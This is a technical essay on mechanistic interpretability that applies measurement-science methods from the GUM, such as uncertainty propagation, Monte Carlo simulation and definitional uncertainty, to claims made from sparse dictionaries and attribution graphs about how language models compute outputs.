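# Error budgets and measurement uncertainty for attribution graphs and sparse dictionaries

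## What do sparse dictionaries and attribution graphs claim about a model?

Sparse dictionaries and attribution graphs are tools of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behavior. A sparse dictionary breaks the network's internal numbers down into features, each of which should stand for one concept. An attribution graph connects the features that are active on one prompt and shows how strongly each raises or lowers the others and the output. Researchers use the two together to describe the steps a language model takes from a prompt to the next word.

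Sparse dictionaries and attribution graphs are both approximations, and people or other models name the features. Attaching an uncertainty to such a description, as a laboratory does to a weight or a length, first requires specifying what the description claims.

Later graph tools build on a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published in *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025). They gave a small 18-layer language model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which ends with the first letter of an invented organisation's acronym, and the model completed it with "DAG".

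### From text to logits

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The numbers that the model computes along the way are its activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe the layers as reading from and writing to a shared channel, the residual stream. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters layer $\ell$, the layer makes two additions:

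$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Attention moves information between token positions. Each attention head computes an attention pattern, a set of weights that determines how much one position takes from each earlier one, and uses it to copy linearly transformed information between them. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the neurons. Most models also normalise, or rescale, the stream before passing it to a component. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more probable.

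Since each layer only adds to the stream, the final vector is a sum of contributions, and we can ask how much each one added to the logit for "DAG". It is harder to find contributions that a person can interpret. Single neurons are often unsuitable because they respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly, so each neuron takes part in representing many concepts. This is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons with mixed meanings can arise without superposition, and that dictionary methods can recover interpretable features even when there is no superposition.

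### Three dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for readable directions in place of readable neurons. It takes an activation vector $x$ and rewrites it in two steps:

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder gives every feature an activation $a_i$, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. The decoder holds one fixed vector per feature and adds these vectors up, each multiplied by its feature's activation. The dictionary has many more features than $x$ has dimensions, but only a few are active on any token. Training minimises

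$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|a\|_1$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction, the second penalises feature activations, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. Researchers usually hold the decoder vectors at unit length, because otherwise training could lower the second term by shrinking the activations and lengthening the vectors, without reducing the number of active features. The two terms conflict, so a dictionary with few active features will normally leave some reconstruction error, $x-\hat{x}$.

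An SAE describes a state but does not explain how the MLP turned its input into its output. A transcoder has the same form but reads the MLP's input $x$ and approximates the MLP's output $y$, so the first term of its loss becomes $\|y-\hat{y}\|^2$. It can therefore stand in for the MLP, but the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that it may predict well through shortcuts or memorised features and miss the original circuit. Transcoder features can also be closer to neurons than discussions of superposition suggest. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) matched the features of transcoders for Gemma 3 4B and other models with their nearest neurons. Most of these transcoders contained a distinct cluster of features that each matched one neuron in both what they read and what they wrote.

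For the acronym, Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps to reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU passes a number through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and returns zero if it does not. Training minimises the sum of two losses over all $L$ layers and the $N$ features in each:

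$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\|\hat{y}^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\|^2, \qquad L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

Here $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ concatenates all the decoder vectors of feature $i$, and $c$ is a constant that the researchers choose. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a very active feature adds hardly more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the penalty approximates a count of active features. Including the decoder's length keeps training from lowering the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder vectors to compensate, which unit-length vectors prevent in an SAE.

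### From dictionary to graph

If one swaps every MLP in the original model for the dictionary's approximation, the result is a replacement model. It runs on any prompt, but errors in early layers feed into later ones, and the largest version for the 18-layer model picked the same most likely token as the original on only about half of the test prompts. For a single prompt one can build something closer. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set out the construction of this local replacement model in detail. In outline:

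1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, its attention patterns and the denominators that normalisation divides by.
2. Put the dictionary in place of each MLP, and at every layer and position add back the reconstruction error $e = y-\hat{y}$ from this prompt.
3. Hold the attention patterns and the denominators constant at their recorded values.

Since $\hat{y}+e=y$, every activation and logit in the local replacement model exactly matches the original model's. This match is not evidence that the dictionary has found the right mechanism, because a dictionary with no active features would also produce it, with the error terms supplying the entire output of every MLP. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. They define mechanistic faithfulness as how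 similarly the replacement and original models respond to a change in an internal activation, which has to be measured experimentally.

The construction makes the computation linear except for each feature's own threshold. The dictionary bypasses the nonlinear MLPs, and attention and normalisation are held constant. The attribution graph shows this linear system. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features at each position, the reconstruction errors and the candidate outputs. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and they have no interpretation.

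An edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s\le\ell<\ell_t}\big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\big)^{T} J_{\ell\to t}\,W_{\text{enc},t}$$

that is, the source's activation times a linear weight. Reading the weight from left to right, the decoder vector is what the source writes at layer $\ell$. The matrix $J_{\ell\to t}$ carries that vector through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads to the target's layer and position. The encoder vector is what the target reads. A CLT feature writes at several layers, hence the sum. Edges from tokens and error nodes follow the same formula with the embedding or error vector in place of the activation and decoder.

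It follows that the input of a feature, before its threshold, is the sum of its incoming edges:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

(*Circuit Tracing* prints $w$ where this formula has $A$, but the surrounding sentence describes a sum of edges. In dictionaries with bias terms, the sum also includes a constant.) Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for saying "DAG" receives 3.0 from features for saying "DA", 1.5 from features for the word "Group", 0.9 from error nodes and −0.4 from everything else. Its input is then 5.0, and with a threshold of 2.5 it is active at 5.0. Without the 3.0 edge, the input would be 2.0, which is below the threshold, so the activation would drop from 5.0 to zero. The edges add up exactly to the feature's input on the original prompt, but removing one can change the activation by more than the value of that edge.

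Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. A pruning step keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output, counted over all paths. With the default settings, pruning cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and loses roughly 20% of the behaviour explained.

### The acronym

A pruned graph is still too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues grouped features by hand. For example, three features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. For this prompt, all that mattered was that the word starts with a D, and all three features had positive edges to the same later nodes. The researchers therefore treated them as one unit, called a supernode. They also tried automated grouping but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed.

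The simplified graph has three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path leads from the word's features to features that promote its first letter in the right position, such as "say D_" and "say _A". These feed "say DAG" and the logit. The word features also have direct edges to the logit, which pass through attention heads but no other features. Features for being inside an acronym also raise the logit. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it works mainly by shaping the attention patterns, which the method takes as given.

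The graph was tested by suppressing supernodes in the original model. Each intervention set every feature in a supernode to the negative of its original activation, kept attention patterns fixed, and measured the total activation of the other supernodes as a fraction of its normal value. Suppressing a word's supernode lowered the activation of the features for its letter. "Say DA_" fell when either "Digital" or "Analytics" was suppressed, as the graph implies.

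This is decent evidence for the outline of the graph, though weaker than it first appears. With attention fixed, a direct edge is almost bound to show up in such an experiment because the same decoder and encoder weights produce both the edge and the effect, as the researchers acknowledge. Effects further downstream are the real test, such as whether suppressing "Digital" lowers the logit through the letter features. For each supernode, the researchers also chose the range of layers that gave the largest drop in the logit. The results depended on the strength of the intervention too. Reversing "say _A", a supernode with one feature, had only a minor effect on the output, and a clear effect required setting the feature to negative five times its original activation.

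### Tools in use in 2025 and 2026

Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, note that Anthropic has kept its training framework private. But there is an open library for the graphs, circuit-tracer (2025), which computes and prunes them and runs interventions, and people can browse features and graphs on the website Neuronpedia. Hanna and Ameisen used circuit-tracer to study five Qwen-3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using ordinary per-layer transcoders with 163,840 features each. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains per-layer transcoders for Gemma-3-4b-it and builds the same kind of graph, and *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) applies transcoder circuits to time-sensitive questions.

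CLTs are rarer, largely because of their size. A CLT for a model with $L$ layers needs $L(L+1)/2$ sets of decoder vectors, so a 16-layer model needs 136, compared with 16 for per-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that a CLT with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,844 hours to train on one H100 GPU. Barez and colleagues list only a few studies that use CLTs and suspect that this is because they are hard to train. Draye and colleagues used CLT-Forge, which is designed to make training easier, to train a CLT with 65,536 features per layer on the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s. They then use circuit-tracer to produce the attribution graph.

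Two graphs of the same prompt may rest on different kinds of dictionary and may be pruned by different amounts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) keeps the 4,096 most influential features, then prunes to 80% of node influence and 95% of edge influence. *Circuit Tracing* defaults to about 80% of node influence and 98% of edge influence, and describes these thresholds as arbitrary.

### Four kinds of claim

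An explanation in terms of features and paths of why a model outputs "DAG" includes claims about what each feature means, which features drive others, which path produced the output, and how much of the output the named parts account for. Any one of these claims can be wrong even if the others are right.

"This feature means 'Digital'" is a *meaning claim*, based on the texts that activate the feature and the tokens it promotes. The analyst sees only a sample of these texts, so the name may be too broad or too narrow for the rest. Ameisen and colleagues found that they had misnamed features even in arithmetic, where they could check every case. Errors can also arise before naming. In feature absorption, a specific feature takes over cases that belong to a general one. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S that does not activate on "short" because a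 feature for "short" activates instead. Grouping features into a supernode requires a further judgement, because the features need to share only the trait that matters on this prompt.

The statement that "Digital" drives "say D_" is an *edge claim*. In the local replacement model, it is exact up to numerical precision. In the original model, it holds only under certain conditions. Changing the activity of "Digital" there may also change attention patterns and normalisation, and the edge includes neither effect. The dictionary may also produce the right MLP output by a route that the original model does not use, in which case the edge describes the dictionary rather than the original model.

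A *path claim* links edges into a causal chain, such as "Digital" activating "say D_", which activated "say DAG", which produced the output "DAG". It inherits the errors of every edge in the chain and also assumes that nothing important is missing. A path cannot be traced back past an error node. By default, the graph also leaves out features that were inactive because others suppressed them, even when that suppression determined the output. When the important computation is the one that determines where the model attends, the graph can be correct but useless. For a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off at "Aunt", Ameisen and colleagues got a graph with edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally", but nothing showing why the model attended to the earlier "Sally".

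The choice of dictionary also affects the path. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the CLT combined them all into features at layer 1. The CLT's path is easier to read, but it is unfaithful to the original model if that model does go through those steps, with features for Denmark and Copenhagen reinforcing each other along the way, as the per-layer graph suggests. Neither graph alone is enough to determine whether the model does this.

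The last kind is a *share claim*, such as "these supernodes account for most of the output". Its meaning depends on what total the share is taken from. The influence scores used for pruning ignore the sign of each edge and rescale the inputs of every node to add up to one. A share of influence therefore measures how much of the graph's rescaled edge weight passes through the chosen parts, which need not match how much the probability of "DAG" would drop if someone removed them. The scores that Ameisen and colleagues report describe whole or pruned graphs. They deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour their simplified diagrams account for, because the diagrams leave out parts that are uninteresting but necessary. Applying a graph's score to its diagram is therefore a mistake, and a better dictionary would not correct it.

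## How does measurement science state an uncertainty, and what must a mechanistic claim supply?

A claim about a model's mechanism, like an ordinary measurement, can be wrong for several different reasons. An instrument's readings scatter, its scale may be slightly off, and the reference weight used to adjust it has its own uncertainty. In the 1970s, laboratories had no agreed way to combine such errors into one figure. The highest authority in metrology, the science of measurement, arranged for 32 national laboratories to be consulted on the problem, and 21 had replied by early 1979. Almost all of them wanted an international procedure, but they disagreed on which one.

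The Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM) is based on a recommendation that a working group drew up in 1980. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), made up of eight international organisations, now maintains the GUM as a series of documents. The central document is JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a lightly corrected version of the 1995 text.

The GUM's rules mainly concern physical quantities but are not limited to them. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), which introduces the series, counts some computations as measurements and allows the measured property to belong to a virtual object, so a language model's activations qualify even though they exist only in a computer. Under the same text, the process should also include a comparison with a measurement standard. This is harder to satisfy for a sparse dictionary,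 which has no obvious equivalent of a certified kilogram to calibrate it against. A change in a probability is a plain number and needs no reference object.

### Error and uncertainty

An error is the difference between a measured value and the actual value of the quantity being measured. Nobody can know the error exactly, since that would require knowing the actual value. Uncertainty is the spread of values we could reasonably attribute to the quantity, given the evidence. A result can happen to be very close to the actual value and still have a large uncertainty.

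A laboratory that knows of a bias should correct for it and include the uncertainty of the correction. For example, a voltmeter slightly changes the voltage it measures. The laboratory can calculate a correction from the resistances of the meter and the circuit, but it knows those resistances only approximately, so some uncertainty remains. JCGM advises against skipping the correction and stating a larger uncertainty instead. An unrecognised bias adds to the error but does not appear in the stated uncertainty. The stated uncertainty also excludes blunders, such as recording data wrongly.

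Researchers can compute a dictionary's reconstruction error exactly on any prompt because they have both the true activation and the approximation, so by these definitions the size of the error is not an uncertainty. They are uncertain about how the unexplained activity affects a claim, such as whether "Digital" would still appear to be a main cause of "DAG" if they could interpret the contents of the error nodes. If the dictionary's errors are known to make a certain kind of edge too strong, researchers should correct the edge rather than put a wide margin around the uncorrected value.

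### The measurement model

The quantity that a measurement should determine is the measurand, $Y$. Laboratories usually calculate it from other quantities:

$$Y = f(X_1, X_2, \ldots, X_N)$$

The function $f$ is the measurement model. To find the power that a resistor gives off, for instance, one can measure the voltage $V$ and the temperature $t$, look up the resistance $R_0$ at a reference temperature $t_0$ and the coefficient $\alpha$ by which resistance changes with temperature, and calculate

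$$P = \frac{V^2}{R_0\,[1+\alpha(t-t_0)]}$$

The model can also be a computer program. It must include every input that contributes significantly to the uncertainty, including corrections. If the resistor is hotter at one end than at the other, the formula may need another input to account for that. Van der Veen, Cox and Possolo (2022) note in *GUM guidance on developing and using measurement models* that all the GUM's methods depend on such a model. An input missing from $f$ contributes nothing to the calculated uncertainty, however much it affects the real result.

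We can put a path claim in this form. Take the path from "Digital" through "say D_" and "say DAG" to the logit for "DAG", which has three edges. Let the factor $w$ of an edge be the share of the target's input that arrives through it. In the invented example of the previous section, one edge supplied 3.0 of a total input of 5.0, so its factor would be 0.6. As long as no feature crosses its threshold, lowering the source by 10% then lowers the target by 6%. The strength of the whole path is the product of its factors:

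$$S = w_1 w_2 w_3$$

Suppose all three factors are 0.8. The path strength is then 0.512, so about half of any small proportional change in "Digital" reaches the logit by this route. The factors are exact in the local replacement model, but the claim is about the original model. Suppose experiments on the original model measure each factor with a standard uncertainty of 0.1. These numbers are invented to show the method.

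### Type A and Type B evaluation

A standard uncertainty is an uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation. There are two ways to obtain one. A Type A evaluation uses the statistics of repeated observations. If $n$ independent observations have the standard deviation $s$, then the standard uncertainty of their mean is

$$u = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

In a JCGM example, 20 temperature readings have a mean of 100.14 °C and a standard deviation of 1.49 °C, so the standard uncertainty of the mean is 0.33 °C.

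A Type B evaluation uses anything else, such as a calibration certificate, earlier data or expert judgement. Often the only information is a pair of limits. If a quantity must lie within a distance $a$ of the midpoint, and we have no reason to favour any value within the limits, we treat all of them as equally probable. The variance of this rectangular distribution gives the standard uncertainty:

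$$u^2 = \frac{1}{2a}\int_{-a}^{a} x^2\,dx = \frac{a^2}{3}, \qquad u = \frac{a}{\sqrt{3}}$$

Someone who knows only that the temperature is between 96 °C and 104 °C would therefore state a standard uncertainty of $4/\sqrt{3}$, or 2.3 °C. If values near the middle are more probable, a triangular distribution may be a better choice, and it lowers the uncertainty to $4/\sqrt{6}$, or 1.6 °C. Under the first rule, an edge factor that could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.97 has a standard uncertainty of $0.17/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.1, the value assumed above.

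The letters A and B refer to how an uncertainty is evaluated, though people often mistake them for random and systematic error. Once both uncertainties are expressed as standard deviations, we treat them alike. Type A is not necessarily more reliable, because a standard deviation estimated from 10 observations of a normal distribution is itself uncertain by about 24%, and even with 50 observations by 10%. Still, guessed limits are weak evidence, and JCGM recommends collecting more data when they account for much of the total uncertainty.

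Recomputing an attribution graph from the same prompt should give almost exactly the same numbers. This shows that the program is repeatable, but gives almost no information about how uncertain a claim based on the graph is. To estimate that uncertainty, researchers have to vary something that could affect the result, such as the prompt, the random seed used to train the dictionary or the analyst who groups the features.

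Researchers also need to consider whether the observations are independent. Fifty paraphrases of one sentence may contain much less information than fifty unrelated prompts, so dividing their standard deviation by $\sqrt{50}$ could make the uncertainty too small. Counting the same effect twice would inflate the uncertainty. For example, if the dictionary's seed already varies between the observations, its effect is part of their scatter, and a separate Type B allowance for seeds would count it again.

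### Combining the three edges

The next step is to find each input's sensitivity coefficient $c_i$, the partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$, which measures how fast the result changes as input $i$ changes. One can calculate it from the formula or measure it by changing that input slightly while holding the others constant. In a neural network, this change would be a small intervention.

The GUM then combines the standard uncertainties with its law of propagation of uncertainty:

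$$u_c^2(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i^2\,u^2(x_i) + 2\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\sum_{j=i+1}^{N} c_i\,c_j\,u(x_i)\,u(x_j)\,r(x_i,x_j)$$

$u_c$ is the combined standard uncertainty. The first sum has one term for each input. The second contains the covariance terms, where $r$ is the correlation between the estimates of two inputs and ranges from −1 to +1. If all the inputs are independent, the second sum is zero.

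For the path, the derivative of $w_1w_2w_3$ with respect to $w_1$ is $w_2w_3$, or 0.64, and the other two coefficients are the same. Each edge therefore contributes $0.64 \times 0.1 = 0.064$. If the errors in the three factors are independent, we add the squares:

$$u_c(S) = \sqrt{3 \times 0.064^2} \approx 0.11$$

If they are fully correlated, so that all three factors are too high or too low together, the contributions simply add up:

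$$u_c(S) = 3 \times 0.064 \approx 0.19$$

With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the answer would be 0.16.

In an example from JCGM, a laboratory calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against the same standard, which has a standard uncertainty of 0.1 ohm, and connects them in series. Treating the ten errors as independent gives an uncertainty of 0.32 ohm for the total resistance. The correct value is 1 ohm, because any error in the standard affects all ten resistors in the same direction. The errors in three edges from one dictionary could easily be correlated in a similar way. An analyst who leaves the correlations out of the calculation is implicitly assuming independence, which is a substantive assumption that needs to be defended.

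JCGM's preferred remedy is to make the shared cause a separate input to the model. Suppose a dictionary multiplies every edge factor by an unknown common factor $g$. If we write each $w_i$ as $g\,v_i$, the path strength becomes $g^3v_1v_2v_3$. The inputs $v_i$ may now be independent, and because $g$ is cubed, a 5% uncertainty in $g$ contributes an uncertainty of about 15% to the path strength.

Correlation between errors can reduce the combined uncertainty. If the measurand is the difference between two edges of equal uncertainty, a fully shared error cancels out. With standard uncertainties of 0.1 each, the difference has an uncertainty of 0.14 if the errors are independent and zero if they are fully correlated. So a dictionary may support the claim that one edge is stronger than another even when it estimates the strength of each poorly.

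To give a range that probably contains the actual value, the GUM multiplies the combined standard uncertainty by a coverage factor $k$, usually between 2 and 3, to get the expanded uncertainty $U = k\,u_c$. With $k=2$, the range covers about 95% of the distribution if the distribution is roughly normal and $u_c$ is estimated from enough data. The path strength would then be 0.51 ± 0.22 with independent errors and 0.51 ± 0.38 with fully correlated ones. The second range runs from 0.13 to 0.90, which hardly supports any claim about how important the path is. Anyone who reports such a range should also give $k$, so that others can recover the standard uncertainty for their own calculations.

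### When a straight line is a bad approximation

The propagation law assumes that $f$ is nearly linear over the range of the uncertainties. This works well for three independent edges, where including the next terms of the Taylor expansion changes the uncertainty only from 0.111 to 0.112. Curvature matters more when the edges are fully correlated, because the path strength is then in effect $w^3$. If $w$ is normally distributed around 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean of $w^3$ is 0.536 rather than 0.512, a shift of about an eighth of the estimate's standard uncertainty.

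JCGM (2025) recorded that the GUM treated non-linear models inconsistently. Its main text corrected the uncertainty for the model's curvature but not the estimate, while one of its examples treated such models correctly. Bich and Pennecchi (2025) describe the amendment that fixes this as the first in thirty years, and ISO published it in July 2026 as *Uncertainty of measurement* (2026). JCGM explains that the corrected estimate agrees with the Monte Carlo estimate whenever the terms beyond the second order are negligible.

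The Monte Carlo method avoids the straight-line assumption. A computer repeatedly draws a value for every input from its probability distribution and calculates $Y$. The results approximate the full distribution of $Y$, which gives the mean, the standard deviation and any range. If inputs are correlated, the computer has to draw them together from a joint distribution. In its 2023 introduction, JCGM treats this method as the standard for checking the simpler propagation law, which is acceptable if the two agree closely enough.

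Attribution graphs involve thresholds, which are a good reason to use Monte Carlo early. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a feature has an input of 3.0 with a standard uncertainty of 0.5 and is active only above 2.5. Above the threshold, the activation equals the input, so the sensitivity coefficient is 1 and the propagation law gives an activation of 3.0 with a standard uncertainty of 0.5.

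If the input is normally distributed, however, about 16% of the Monte Carlo draws fall below the threshold and give an activation of zero. The mean activation is 2.6 and the standard deviation is 1.2, more than twice what the law gives. Even these two numbers describe the activation badly, because it is never between zero and 2.5, and this split carries through to everything further along the path. It would be more informative to report a 16% chance that the feature is off and describe the values it takes when it is on.

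Monte Carlo does not correct a wrong model, though. If the path from "Digital" to "DAG" depends on a change in attention that $w_1w_2w_3$ leaves out, a million draws will give a precise distribution for the wrong quantity.

### What is the measurand of a mechanistic claim?

The GUM's procedure begins with specifying the measurand, and the detail needed depends on the accuracy required. To measure a one-metre steel bar to the nearest millimetre, it is enough to specify its length, but to measure it to the nearest micrometre, one must also specify the temperature and pressure, because the bar's length varies slightly with both.

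If the specification leaves such conditions open, several values fit it equally well. The resulting spread is definitional uncertainty, which has its own entry in the 2026 draft of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, the companion to the GUM. Only a better definition, not a better ruler, can reduce it.

The statement "'Digital' helps to produce 'DAG'" leaves a great deal open. It could refer to at least three different things:

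| Candidate | Example of a statement | Kind of property |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an output in the graph | "Say DAG" supplies 60% of the input to the logit | Quantity |
| Effect of a declared intervention on the original model | Reversing "Digital" lowers the logit by 2.0 on average over a stated set of prompts | Quantity |
| Meaning of a feature | This feature stands for the word "Digital" | Nominal property |

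A share in a graph is easy to calculate and is a proper quantity, since one share can be twice another, but its value depends on the denominator. In the earlier invented example, a feature received 3.0 from "say DA", 1.5 from the word "Group", 0.9 from error nodes and −0.4 from everything else. The share of "say DA" is 60% if we divide by the total of 5.0. It is 52% if we ignore the signs and divide by 5.8, much as the influence scores used for pruning do, and 73% if we leave out the error nodes. All three answers are correct. A report that gives "the share" without a denominator therefore leaves a range of 21 percentage points, which the rectangular rule would convert to a standard uncertainty of about 6 points. It is far better to name the denominator, which removes this uncertainty completely.

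Once everything is specified, including the dictionary, the prompt and the pruning, the share is exact up to numerical precision. The uncertainty is this small because of the choice of measurand. JCGM describes a voltage standard whose relative uncertainty is 2 parts in 100 million when the laboratory reports the voltage as a ratio to an agreed reference value, and twenty times as large when it reports the voltage in volts, because the agreed value has its own uncertainty in volts. Similarly, a share of 60% in the local replacement model describes that model. A claim about the original model must also include the uncertainty of the step from one model to the other, which may be most of the total.

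Measuring the effect of an intervention on the original model avoids this step, because researchers change that model and observe what happens. The effect takes longer to define, however. The definition must state which features are changed and to what values, at which layers and positions, whether attention patterns stay fixed, and whether the outcome is a logit or a probability. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed "say _A" at different strengths, they saw a minor effect and a clear one. These are values of different measurands, so they do not contradict each other, and the difference between them is not an error.

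The definition must also specify the prompts. A prompt without the word "Digital" has no "Digital" supernode, so the claim needs either a set of prompts that contain the word, such as prompts about invented organisations with "Digital" in their names, or a rule for choosing the corresponding features on other prompts. If the analyst picks the features or layers with the largest effect on each prompt, that selection is also part of the procedure, and it biases the result upwards.

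The uncertainty also depends on whether the claim concerns the average effect or the effect on single prompts. Suppose researchers draw 100 independent prompts from a large population and find an average drop of 2.0 in the logit, with a standard deviation of 1.0 between prompts. The standard uncertainty of the average is 0.1, but the drop on a new prompt could easily be 1 or 3. When a phenomenon has a distribution of values, JCGM treats the numbers that describe the distribution as separate measurands, so researchers should report both the average of 2.0 and the spread of 1.0, each with its own uncertainty. If the claim covers only the 100 prompts tested, sampling adds no uncertainty.

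This second candidate seems to me the best of the three as a basis for a stated uncertainty.

The effect of a fully specified intervention has a definite value, even if "the mechanism" does not. It also concerns the original model, and other researchers can repeat the measurement. However, an effect on the output does not establish which path produced it. Reversing "Digital" could lower the logit for "DAG" through "say D_" or through the direct edges to the logit, and the total effect would be the same.

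To test the path, researchers need to compare the graph's predictions with the original model's behavior, including at the intermediate features. Laboratories similarly determine a shop scale's error by testing it with weights whose own uncertainty is negligible. Here the original model's response corresponds to the weights, and the graph's prediction corresponds to the scale's reading.

### Names and other categories

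The meaning of a feature is a nominal property, a category without magnitude, like a blood group. Blood groups A and B are different, but neither is greater than the other. Similarly, "Digital" and "words that start with D" are different names for a feature, with no distance between them. A name has no mean, standard deviation or partial derivative, so it cannot be an input to the propagation law.

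Scores for how clearly a feature can be interpreted are ordinal. If raters give marks from 1 to 5, a 4 is better than a 2, but it is not necessarily twice as good, and the step from 1 to 2 may not equal the step from 4 to 5. Averaging the marks assumes that these steps are equal.

We can still measure quantities that bear on a name, such as what fraction of the texts that activate the feature contain "Digital", and what fraction of the texts that contain "Digital" activate the feature. The first is low if the name is too narrow, and the second is low if the name is too broad. Both fractions have a standard uncertainty if the texts are a random sample. Before measuring either, the analyst has to decide whether the name describes what activates the feature or what the feature promotes in the output, since the two can differ. Without that decision, the name is incompletely defined, just as the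 length of a steel bar is when its temperature is unspecified.

Metrologists have begun to develop a separate vocabulary for categories. The ISO/IEC draft, which was open for voting from 21 April to 14 July 2026, has a new chapter of twenty entries on nominal properties, mostly adapted from a vocabulary for clinical laboratories. Determining a nominal property is called an "examination" to distinguish it from measurement. The chapter also includes counterparts to many measurement terms, including examination standards, calibration, traceability and examination uncertainty.

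An examination standard for feature names would be a set of features whose meanings are already beyond doubt. Arithmetic features come closest, but they are a narrow basis for judging names in ordinary text.

Work on machine-learning classifiers is at an earlier stage. A classifier that labels an image or a document performs something like an examination, so its results should have an examination uncertainty. According to JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the working group responsible for the GUM held a workshop on artificial intelligence in November 2025 to find out how it could contribute, with four presentations by experts from national metrology institutes. The group concluded that the two fields need a shared terminology, that metrological principles can help assure the quality of AI data and results, and that uncertainty matters in classification and examination tasks. These conclusions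 do not yet amount to a procedure. None of the twelve published and planned parts of the GUM that JCGM listed in 2023 is on machine learning.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what "uncertainty" should mean. The established definition refers to the spread of values, which suits a length but not a name. The GUM working group has proposed defining it as the doubt about a value that remains after the measurement. About 900 people attended a webinar on the proposal in July 2025. Of the roughly 450 who responded, two thirds were in favour, though half wanted more justification. The vocabulary's working group kept the old definition in its draft and used the clinical vocabulary's definition for examination uncertainty.

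The GUM does have a worked-out procedure for one kind of category, a verdict that depends on a quantity. For example, a factory part passes if its length is within set limits, but because the measured length is uncertain, some bad parts will pass and some good ones will fail. The conformity assessment guidance that JCGM summarises shows how to control these risks by setting stricter limits for the measured value.

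Claims such as "this path accounts for most of the effect" have the same structure. If "most" means more than half, the path strength of 0.51 barely passes. Assuming a normal distribution, the probability that the actual value exceeds 0.5 is about 54% if the errors are independent and slightly less if they are correlated. To be 95% sure with the same standard uncertainties, we would need an estimate of at least 0.68 for independent errors or 0.82 for correlated ones.

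This procedure cannot settle a feature's name, because the name does not come from a limit on a quantity. The natural way to state the uncertainty is to give each candidate name a probability, for example 70% for "Digital", 20% for "technology words" and 10% for anything else. These probabilities should not go into the standard uncertainty of the path strength, because renaming a feature changes none of its edges. If the name is wrong, the path strength is still 0.51 ± 0.22, but the path starts from something other than "Digital".

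## How much of a model's activity does a dictionary miss, and is the missing part random?

Any claim based on a sparse dictionary leaves out whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. How much this could change the claim depends on the size of the reconstruction error and whether the error behaves like noise. Noise that is independent across tokens would mostly cancel out over many tokens, but an error determined by the input might not.

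### Fraction of variance unexplained

The usual measure of size is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper for a large set of open dictionaries, define it as the dictionary's mean squared error divided by the error that results from always predicting the average activation:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\mu\|^2}$$

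Here $\mu$ is the mean activation over the dataset. For a transcoder, the MLP's output $y$ replaces $x$. A dictionary with perfect reconstruction has an FVU of 0, and one that does no better than predicting the mean has an FVU of 1.

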